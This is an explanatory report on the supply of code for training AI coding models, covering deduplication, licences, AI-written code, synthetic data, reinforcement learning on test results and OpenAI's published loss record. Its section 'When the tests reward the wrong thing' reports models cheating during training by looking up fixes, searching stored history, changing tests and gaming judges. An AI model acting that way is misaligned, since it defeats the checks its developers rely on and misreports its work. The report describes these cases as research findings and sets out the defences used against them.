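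Removing near-duplicates makes the dataset smaller but better. Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on several sets of Python files, and every set produced better results after they removed the near-duplicates. Repeating a small part of the data many times can be especially harmful. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data a hundred times made an 800-million-parameter model perform no better than a model half its size.

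The quality filters then cut v3 from 99.3 to 15.9 terabytes. They resemble the filters for Codex, but also drop files with large blocks of encoded data and limit how much is kept of a few very common formats. Much of what they remove is probably data and markup. In v2, 32 popular languages made up only a fifth of the text left after removing near-duplicates. A less selective developer could keep far more. At the same number of bytes per token, the full 99.3 terabytes would come to about 31 trillion tokens.

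### Licences, opt-outs and the courts

A permissive licence lets anyone reuse code with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to share that program on the same terms. Kocetkov and colleagues detected no licence in 82% of the 137 million repositories they downloaded, and the public has no right to reuse code without a licence.

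The first version of The Stack included only permissively licensed code. In 30 popular languages, this reduced the data from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1, and removing near-duplicates left 1.45. Models with 350 million parameters roughly matched Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen when trained on permissively licensed Python, but did much better when trained on Python under all licences.

The later versions also include files with no licence, but still exclude copyleft code, which makes up roughly 20% to 25% of the files on GitHub according to Shape of Code's *Obtaining source code for training LLMs*.

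Owners' objections have removed very little code. Before training on BigCode's *The Stack* v2, Lozhkov and colleagues deleted 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations, removing 22,066 files from a collection of hundreds of millions. Requests still come in, and the page for the first version of *The Stack* records removals up to July 2026.

Court rulings could remove much more. Programmers filed a class action over GitHub Copilot in November 2022. The case had not reached a jury when the blog Shape of Code discussed it in 2024 and predicted that appeals would take years. Hugging Face still included unlicensed code in 2026, so the litigation has not yet reduced the open supply.

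A ruling against training on copyleft code would leave The Stack unchanged, though other developers might lose up to a quarter of their public code. A ruling against training on unlicensed code would be far more serious, because if the proportions from 2022 still hold, permissively licensed code makes up only about a seventh of v3, or some 700 billion tokens.

### How much of the growth is new code

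Looser rules can explain nearly all of the growth between v1 and v2. Python is the easiest case to check. The 2022 crawl contained 738 gigabytes of Python, of which 191 had permissive licences, and removing near-duplicates reduced those 191 to 80. If the rest of the crawl had the same share of near-duplicates, all of it would have yielded about 310 gigabytes, or between 230 and 250 without copyleft code. After near-duplicates were removed, v2 had 233 gigabytes, so BigCode had already downloaded about enough Python in 2022 to match it.

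BigCode's *The Stack dedup* records that v1 itself doubled from 1.5 to 3 terabytes when the team expanded it from 30 programming languages to 358 and revised its list of licences.

From v2 to v3, the training set grew eightfold in bytes, which breaks down into three factors:

8.0 ≈ 1.7 × 1.8 × 2.6

The collected files grew by a factor of 1.7. The share left after removing near-duplicates rose from 48% to 87%, a factor of 1.8. That increase was partly a correction, since *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug had made v2 discard more files than intended. The factor of 2.6 comes from the final filtering. The quality tests were much the same, so higher limits on common languages are a likely cause. For example, Lozhkov and colleagues had kept only 200 gigabytes each of Java and JavaScript.

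Even the factor of 1.7 overstates how much new code people had published. BigCode downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories itself for v1, but took v2 from an archive that supplied only 104 million. Part of the increase to 224 million in v3 therefore came from more complete collection.

Comparing v3 with the original 2022 crawl avoids this problem. That crawl held 92.4 terabytes, including copyleft code. Adding a similar share of copyleft code to v3 would bring it to about 150 terabytes, which implies growth of roughly 15% a year. The true rate could be twice that, because v3 leaves out text in unrecognised formats that the 2022 crawl probably kept. But even 30% a year is far below the 2.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in training datasets. This is strong evidence that developers can't keep scaling up simply by collecting what programmers publish each year.

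### What size of model the supply suits

In the test by Luo and colleagues, 150 tokens per parameter worked best. At that ratio, 4.9 trillion tokens would suit a model of about 33 billion parameters, which would take about 10^24 operations to train. Leading models are much larger, so by this calculation they already need more code than is publicly available.

The answer depends heavily on the ratio, however, and the best ratio changes with the computing budget.

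| Assumption about the best ratio | Tokens per parameter | Model size for 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule for text | 20 | 245 billion |
| Lowest point of a curve through the three test results | 80 | 61 billion |
| Falls slightly with compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found | 116 | 42 billion |
| Best of the three tested | 150 | 33 billion |
| Rises with compute, as Luo and colleagues predict | 420 | 12 billion |

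The two rows with a changing ratio start from the best test model, which had 2.27 billion parameters and was trained on 341 billion tokens. In the formula from Luo and colleagues, the best model size is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of 0.61. With fourteen times as much data, the best model is therefore only about five times as large.

These ratios also come mainly from models trained only on code, whereas leading models also learn from ordinary text and mathematics. If code were half of the training data, the same 4.9 trillion tokens of code would be enough for a model of 65 billion parameters at 150 tokens per parameter. But text is only a partial substitute for code.

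Having too little code to reach the best ratio may raise the loss only slightly. For a model with 33 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 0.245 with the 775 billion tokens of code in v2, 0.236 with v3, and 0.230 with ten times as much as v3. These predictions go beyond the range of the experiments, but they suggest that a shortage of code would slow improvement rather than stop it.

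Some developers already use more code than v3 contains. Microsoft AI apparently trained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 16 trillion tokens of code, over three times v3's total. A developer can reach such a total by filtering less strictly, repeating code, or adding private or generated code.

### Using the same code more than once

Repetition is the simplest way to stretch the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained some 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, on data they repeated to varying degrees. They then fitted a formula for how much fresh data the repeated data was worth. If a developer has U distinct tokens and makes n passes over them, the equivalent amount of fresh data is

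U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15.4))]

Four passes over the same data are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh data. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times, forty are worth 15.2 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. The gains begin to fade after about the fourth pass. The tenth pass adds a little over half as much as an equal amount of fresh data would, and the fortieth adds less than a tenth as much.

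By this formula, four passes over v3 would be equivalent to about 18 trillion fresh tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model of about 120 billion parameters, compared with 33 billion for a single pass.

Lozhkov and colleagues followed this advice when they trained the three StarCoder2 code models on v2, making between 4.5 and 5.3 passes over each model's data. The largest model, with 15 billion parameters, trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, or more than 270 per parameter, but only 913 billion of those tokens were distinct. It matched or outperformed the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, so heavy repetition is at least compatible with good results. However, the team did not train the same model on fresh code for comparison.

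Repeated code may help less than the formula suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula mainly to ordinary text, and repetition may do more harm with code. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a lack of distinct data hurts larger models more. Larger models have more capacity to memorise their training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

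Better training methods can offset some of this. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens of text, and tuning the training settings cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. One of the changes was a much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero.

They also trained the model to predict the next token from copies of the training data with random tokens hidden. On text, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct data. On code from v2, it lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, up to 1.4 billion parameters. These experiments used about one fifty-thousandth as much data as v3 contains, so how much leading models would benefit is unknown.

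### Code outside the public crawl

The largest supply of code for training is probably in private repositories. *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, from It's FOSS, reports GitHub's figures that 63% of its 630 million repositories were public in 2025, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. The number of contributions does not show how much distinct code they contain, however.

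Open datasets do little to fill this gap. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, notes that well-known earlier datasets drew only on public repositories. A company can train on its own code and pay others for theirs, but it cannot download the rest. This gives an advantage to companies that own a lot of software or have customers willing to share theirs.

Edit histories are another source of training text, but most of that text is repetition. Git, the system behind GitHub, keeps every saved version of every file, and an edit usually changes only a few lines. Chopra measured the histories of 306 active public repositories and found that a typical history holds 19 times as much text as the current code. In a typical repository, 8.7% of the text in a changed file is new, and in large, mature projects the share is only 1.9%.

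In Chopra's sample of projects with at least 200 commits, the full history contains about twice as much code as the current version after near-duplicates are removed. Including histories could therefore roughly double the supply of training code from such projects. The gain for GitHub as a whole would be smaller, because many public repositories have only a few commits.

Version histories are useful mainly because they show how programmers change code, which finished files do not. The Chinese company ByteDance trained its Seed-Coder family of code models on about 100 billion tokens of commits. Histories can also leak test answers. Chopra found that the correct fix for a typical SWE-bench problem survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed, and a developer has to check all of them to keep the answer out of training.

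Code reviews add less training data than their number suggests. GitHub users propose changes through pull requests, which others can discuss before accepting. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered about 300 million pull requests. They removed those from bots, those that nobody had approved or merged, and many others, then sampled the rest to favour variety. The 3.3 million they kept came to 19.5 billion tokens, about 2% of the training data for their largest model.

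Coding sessions with AI assistants record the user's request, the failed attempts and the user's corrections, which public repositories mostly lack. In 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. Companies with popular coding tools can collect such records every day, but the total amount is not public.

The Software Heritage archive, a non-profit collection of the world's source code, is less of an extra source than its size implies. In January 2025 it held more than 22 billion source files from about 345 million projects, according to Gent (2025), in *Initiative Aims to Enable Ethical Coding LLMs*. Chopra gives a more recent count of 30.2 billion distinct files. Shape of Code estimated the archive's size in tokens as of July 2023:

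16 billion files × 64 lines per file × 10 tokens per line ≈ 10 trillion tokens

The same assumptions would now give about 19 trillion. But the archive stores old versions of files as well as current ones, so a large part of this total is the repetition that Chopra measured. And over 95% of the archive's contents in late 2021 had come from GitHub. Software Heritage asks AI developers to release their models openly, list the archive data they used and let programmers opt out. The leading companies are unlikely to accept these conditions.

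### AI-written code on public sites

GitHub is now growing much faster than the 15% a year estimated above, mainly because of AI. Commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes the growth as sixfold in a year.

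These counts do not fit well with earlier ones. heise online's *GitHub* reported only about a billion commits for all of 2025, while a sixfold increase implies more than that in September alone. GitHub has probably counted different things in different years, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

The share of pull requests started by AI agents is a better guide to who is doing the work. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports from GitHub's figures that this share rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the number started by people also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million.

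This share of pull requests is not the share of new code that AI writes, because one pull request may change a single line and another may add a whole program. People also use AI to write code that they submit themselves, so AI's share of new code could well be above 40%. A sixfold rise in commits also doesn't mean six times as much useful training data, since most commits add little new text.

The evidence does not yet show whether AI-written code in public repositories helps or harms the models that train on it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* suggests comparing code from before and after coding assistants became common, and studying the effect on models trained on it. AI-written code that people accept has often passed tests and human review, so it could be better than the average GitHub file. But it could also make training data more uniform, as other generated text can, and spread models'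 common mistakes.

The filters behind The Stack would not separate human-written code from AI-written code. They remove files marked as automatically generated, but code from an AI assistant usually has no such mark. The crawl for v3 ended in August 2025, before the surge of 2026, so the next one will contain a much larger share of AI-written code. Developers who want mostly human-written code may come to value older crawls, even though they don't cover newer programming tools and language versions.

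## Training on generated code and on test results

Developers who have used most of the public code can generate more training material with models. They can have a model write or rewrite programs, filter out the bad ones, and train the next model on the rest. They can also have a model attempt programming tasks and learn from the test results. Codex-S, which was trained on practice problems that Codex had screened, was a small forerunner of both methods.

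### Code that models write or rewrite

The most cautious way to generate training code is to start from a human program. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), a language model rewrites Python code instead of only filtering it. The model makes the style and structure uniform and turns fragments into programs that work on their own. For the same amount of computation, pretraining on the rewritten code gave better results on coding tests. Some of that gain probably comes from the rewriting model, which learned from far more code than the fragment it is rewriting and can add what the original programmer left out.

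*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, measured how much generated text a model can use by training over 1,000 models on web text, generated text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text. Textbooks that a model had written from scratch worked less well, and mixtures containing them showed signs of "model collapse", the decline that theory predicts when models learn from other models' output.

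The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. At that share, generated text adds only about 40% to a stock of human text, so most of the benefit comes from faster learning. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that the gains from generated data levelled off near 300 billion tokens in experiments on mathematics. Neither result carries over directly to code, because a computer can run a generated program and discard it if it fails.

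The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used such a filter to train a model for a tedious job. The model has to get someone else's software project running, then write a script that detects whether a known bug is present. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe the process:

1. The model receives a project and a bug fix that its programmers made. It tries several times to install what the project needs and write the script.
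2. A program runs each script on the code before and after the fix. The script must fail on the first version and pass on the second.
3. A language model reads the script and rejects it if it merely searches the source files for the text of the fix, without running the code.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the records of the attempts that survive.

The resulting model succeeded on 78.4% of 320 test cases, slightly more than the 77.8% scored by Claude Opus 4.5, a leading proprietary model. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger Qwen model, scored 48.8%. The two Qwen models differ in more than this training, so the gap of almost 30 points is only a rough estimate of how much the generated examples helped.

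*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests versions of one small model. Before the extra training, the model earned 21.7% of the points in a single attempt at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After three passes over material from stronger "teacher" models, it earned 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points. Learning from a teacher is therefore a very effective way to pass ability to other models, but it cannot explain how the best model gained its ability.

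### One task through the training loop

Reinforcement learning on test results does not need a teacher model. Microsoft AI describes the training of MAI-Thinking-1 in enough detail to follow a single contest problem through it.

The model first writes 16 attempts at a problem, each containing its reasoning and a program. The training system runs every program on the problem's tests and gives the attempt a reward. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts pass, the system drops the problem. Otherwise, the model writes another 112 attempts, and the system keeps the problem only if between 10% and 80% of all 128 pass.

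It then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 32 of the 128 attempts pass and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A success counts for more when successes are rare, with an advantage of 3 if only 10% of attempts pass and 0.5 if 80% pass. If all attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

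Finally, the system adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage, with a limit on how far one update can go. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the system cannot distinguish the lines that made the program work from the rest. It favors useful steps only because they appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. After five updates, the system uses the improved model to write new attempts.

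These rules limit practice to problems of medium difficulty. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has about a 15% chance of getting past the first 16 attempts, and then almost no chance of being solved in at least 10% of 128 attempts. It becomes usable only if practice on other problems makes it easier for the model.

Microsoft AI repeated this loop for thousands of steps, raising the maximum length of an attempt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Each doubling of the amount of training added about the same number of points on contest programming and repository tasks. The final model scored 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of contest problems, and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro. It had started with no examples of step-by-step reasoning and used nothing from other companies' models. This is good evidence that a model can learn to program well through practice, without copying a stronger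 model.

Other runs levelled off much sooner. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports that practice raised a model's score from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench. But on tasks like those it practised on, the model had gained 8 to 10 points by step 40 and stayed at that level. The code-repair training in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) typically stopped improving after 40 to 50 steps. Microsoft AI had more practice material, including 160,000 contest problems and over 5 million maths and science questions, and had put much work into keeping long runs stable. Either could explain why its gains lasted longer.

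### Turning software projects into tasks

Everyday programming jobs usually don't come with tests, as contest problems do, so developers build tasks from GitHub pull requests that fix a reported bug and add tests for the fix. The task builder restores the project to its state before the fix, shows the model the bug report, and hides the fix and the new tests. The model earns the reward if its change passes the tests that the original fix made pass and doesn't break any that passed before.

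This process turns very few pull requests into tasks. Microsoft AI began with nearly all the material it could find on GitHub and ended with about one task for every 400 pull requests.

| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Accepted, small, with tests and a linked bug report or request | 4.87 million |
| Project installs and runs | 2.08 million |
| At least one test fails before the fix and passes after it | 745,452 |
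| Gives the right result in repeated checks | 265,617 |

The final tasks came from 94,044 repositories. For comparison, Hugging Face's latest crawl covered 224 million, so fewer than one public repository in 2,000 supplied a task.

The Qwen team started with 33.3 million pull requests, narrowed them to about a million, and got 807,693 tasks from 52,000 repositories. Its model could write a new test when a project's own tests were hard to run. Letting the model revise test scripts that had failed the before-and-after check raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one set of pull requests.

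The larger count does not necessarily mean more good tasks. The Qwen team found vague task descriptions and tests that did not match the descriptions. It built an automatic judge of task quality, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time. By that measure, the team's tasks were about as good as those in an earlier public collection. Microsoft AI also found vague descriptions, some as short as "fix things", so a model would have to guess what the hidden tests checked. It used an AI agent to rewrite them.

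Both companies also worked around the shortage of good pull requests. The Qwen team made 90,571 of its tasks from pull requests with no linked report, using their titles and descriptions instead. Microsoft AI generated new problems and tests for projects that ran properly but had failed its other checks. *CodeMidas* derives tasks from source code. Methods like these make the supply of tasks depend less on how many bugs programmers have documented and more on how many projects a computer can install and run.

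That is still a constraint, and it is tighter for some programming languages than others. The Qwen team's model got 85% of Python projects working but only 57.5% of those in C and C++. Each attempt to build a task ran on its own virtual machine. Training adds to the cost, although small experiments are affordable. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a run with a 9-billion-parameter model took 168 to 401 hours of AI chip time, or about one to two days on a machine with eight chips.

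### When the tests reward the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that passes the tests, including tricks. If one attempt in 128 passes by cheating and the others fail, its advantage is about 11, far more than an honest success usually gets. Microsoft AI's rule against problems with very few successes would discard that group, but not one in which the trick was already common.

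Microsoft AI used a language model to flag possible cheating and had people review what it flagged. They found three main kinds of cheating. Sometimes the model being trained looked up the original fix on the internet, so the company restricted network access. Sometimes it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the fix, so the company deleted all history after the task's starting point. In other cases it changed the tests. The company now restores the test files before grading, but a program can still interfere with the software that runs the tests or change when two values count as equal. Microsoft AI keeps strengthening its defences against this, which suggests it does not consider the problem solved.

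Models also take shortcuts when they build tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished broken code from fixed code in 85.0% of the Qwen team's test cases, but in about 7% of cases the script never properly ran the code. A model trained on such tasks could earn rewards for incorrect programs that contain the right words. Even well-known test sets have faults of this kind. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* excludes two SWE-bench Verified tasks because a model can pass them without changing anything.

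Good tests can also leave out qualities that matter, such as speed. According to *RLPF* (2026), a model rewarded only for correctness solved 50.0% of a set of performance problems but beat the reference speed on 31.7%, so more than a third of its correct programs were no faster than the reference. When the reward included speed, about 85% of the correct programs beat the reference. Ordinary tests also rarely measure security or readability, so a developer who wants those qualities has to find a way to score them.

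When work can't be checked automatically, another model usually judges it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a language model to grade code repairs because most of its repair tasks had no working test environment. The average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, so such grades can be useful. But a model can learn to game a judge just as it can game a test, and Microsoft AI found that rewards from judges were more prone to gaming than rewards from automatic checks. Practice should therefore improve bug fixing, which tests can check, more than deciding what to build.

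### Whether practice adds ability

If training takes a model from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it every time, the model becomes far more useful, but researchers disagree about whether it has learned to do anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. In their longest series of measurements, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems.

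| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did much better than the model it came from when each had one attempt, but slightly worse when each had 256, where it fell further behind as training continued. On new problems, the last 300 training steps raised the single-attempt score by about three points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than four.

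The pattern was similar in programming. Yue and colleagues gave the original and trained models many attempts at each contest problem. In one stretch of about 50 problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. They had 19 of these in common, so training gained one problem and lost four. The researchers also found that the original model already gave a fairly high probability to answers from a trained mathematics model. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while learning from a stronger teacher can add new ones.

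This result is unsurprising given how the training works. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, yet those are the problems that would extend its range. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly leave the range of problems a model can solve unchanged.

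Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the decline comes from training too long on solved problems. A typical system makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the true success rate is probably around 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and can only make the model favour certain approaches more strongly, which may leave it unable to solve other problems.

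They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, making the wrong answers less likely. On harder tests, its pass@256 rose above the original model's. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems, while standard training lowered it to 46.7%. On three larger tests, the refined method roughly matched the original model. The experiment is stronger evidence that training can avoid narrowing the range of problems a model can solve than that it can greatly widen that range.

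Loss of variety also threatens training, which works by comparing a model's attempts and can't learn from 128 copies of the same program. Microsoft AI measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When the spread falls below a target, the system allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The company also restarted some runs by fine-tuning an earlier version of the model on about a million of the model's own successful attempts. Attempts from several late stages of training worked better than attempts from the last stage alone, probably because they were more varied.

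The most direct evidence that practice can add ability comes from a programming experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used a small programming language based on Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Both the language and the puzzles were new, so no model could have seen either. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

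Rewarding the model only for complete solutions taught it nothing, as the sceptics would predict. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of tests passed. The model began to learn, but its progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles it had not practised.

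This shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do, but not that ordinary training often does so. The model practiced on 742 puzzles of one kind. In separate experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution.

Real software tasks do offer the partial credit that made the difference. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 attempts at DeepSWE tasks that a model failed before its training. The typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of the failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. Much of what the model learns from training on such tasks may be the care needed to finish a nearly correct job. The trained model also took a median of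 98 steps per task, down from 150.

Training may add more new abilities when a model uses tools, because what the model finds at one step can change what it does next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each of 200 test questions. It solved ten questions that the original model never solved and failed two that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But 64 attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about an even chance of failing all 64.

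Model size may also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model did worse on contest mathematics after reinforcement learning than its original version when both were allowed many attempts per problem. A 32-billion-parameter model beat its original version at every number of attempts. On logic puzzles, which were probably rarer in pretraining, training extended the range of problems both models could solve. Most of the evidence for scepticism comes from small models, so it is a weak guide to the largest ones.

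*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is a flawed measure because it counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, training helped at every k. The flaw matters less for code, because programs rarely pass their tests by luck.

The sceptics are therefore mostly right about standard training on short problems, but on long ones reliability becomes harder to separate from ability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It will complete the job about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 10,000 attempts will probably all fail. If practice raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the job 37% of the time. It can then do a job that was previously out of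 reach in practice, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

### How much human code the methods still need

Practice greatly reduces how much human material each further gain requires. One pass through Microsoft AI's 160,000 contest problems, at 128 attempts each, could yield up to 20 million programs with test results. The tasks can be reused because a better model will make different attempts. A shortage of new public code therefore need not stop progress on skills that tests can measure.

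But practice starts from what the model learned in pretraining. The Pythia models that solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts would have had no successes to learn from, and *The Invisible Leash* calls it doubtful that such training could bring out advanced reasoning in a model as weak as 2019's GPT-2. Partial credit can help a model past its first failures, as it did with the robot puzzles, but only if the model can already write programs that pass some of the tests.

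MAI-Thinking-1 is an example of this dependence on human-made material. Microsoft AI used no generated data in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written text from what it collected. Such filtering will become harder as AI-written code spreads on GitHub. The practice tasks also came largely from people, in the form of contest problems, bug reports, fixes and tests. Models also need material about new programming languages and libraries before they can practise using them.

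Rewriting existing code and practising on tests both fit the advice of Luo and colleagues to improve the data instead of only collecting more. Both methods get more out of each human-written program, and they make working projects with good tests the scarce resource, rather than code in general. A company that already has a capable model and many such projects can improve the model a lot without much new code. A company that starts with little code would have to copy a stronger model or find more code before practice could help it much.

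## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's training records show

The scaling experiments on code stopped at models with a few billion parameters. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of how well their much larger models predict code. Both records show prediction still improving, but neither company disclosed how much code it had trained on.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the first record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. All the figures are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not later stages of training. Pachocki hopes developers will agree on common limits for log-perplexity and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

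overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the first two losses in this table. The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
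| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. These probabilities vary widely, and may be close to 1 for a closing bracket but much lower for the name of a new variable.

OpenAI computed every loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The losses are therefore an unusually direct measure of how well the models predict code. Scores on coding tests also depend on the format of the answers, the number of attempts and the quality of the checker, and strong models soon reach the maximum score.

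But as Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the number measures next-token prediction, not success at a task. It also comes from one company's code, which may differ from code written elsewhere.

### Seven times faster since February

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the join in February 2026, the date that best fits the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

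A fall of 0.022 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^0.022, or 1.022. A year at the old rate raises a probability of 40% to 40.9%, and a year at the new rate raises it to 46.8%. The difference grows over longer stretches of code. For a typical line of ten tokens, a year at the old rate makes the model 1.25 times as likely to predict the whole line exactly, and a year at the new rate makes it almost five times as likely.

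According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about one half. The loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about ten weeks at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old one.

The figure of seven is uncertain. The second line is based on at most six models released within nine months. The first line averages over a period of very uneven progress. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, while o3, two years later, improved on GPT-4 by less than 0.01. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started falling again with GPT-5.3. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR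 föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Whether the measurement changed

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the record may not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 910/950, or 0.958. The model would appear to have lost two years of progress at the old rate.

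An uncorrected change in 2024 could therefore have hidden real progress by making the early trend look too flat, but it could not by itself make the loss fall in 2026. Reporting the loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. The bigger danger is that later models may have trained on newer versions of the same files, or on very similar code, which would lower their loss on this sample more than on other code. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but a second sample from outside OpenAI would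 be a useful check.

### Two years of work arriving at once

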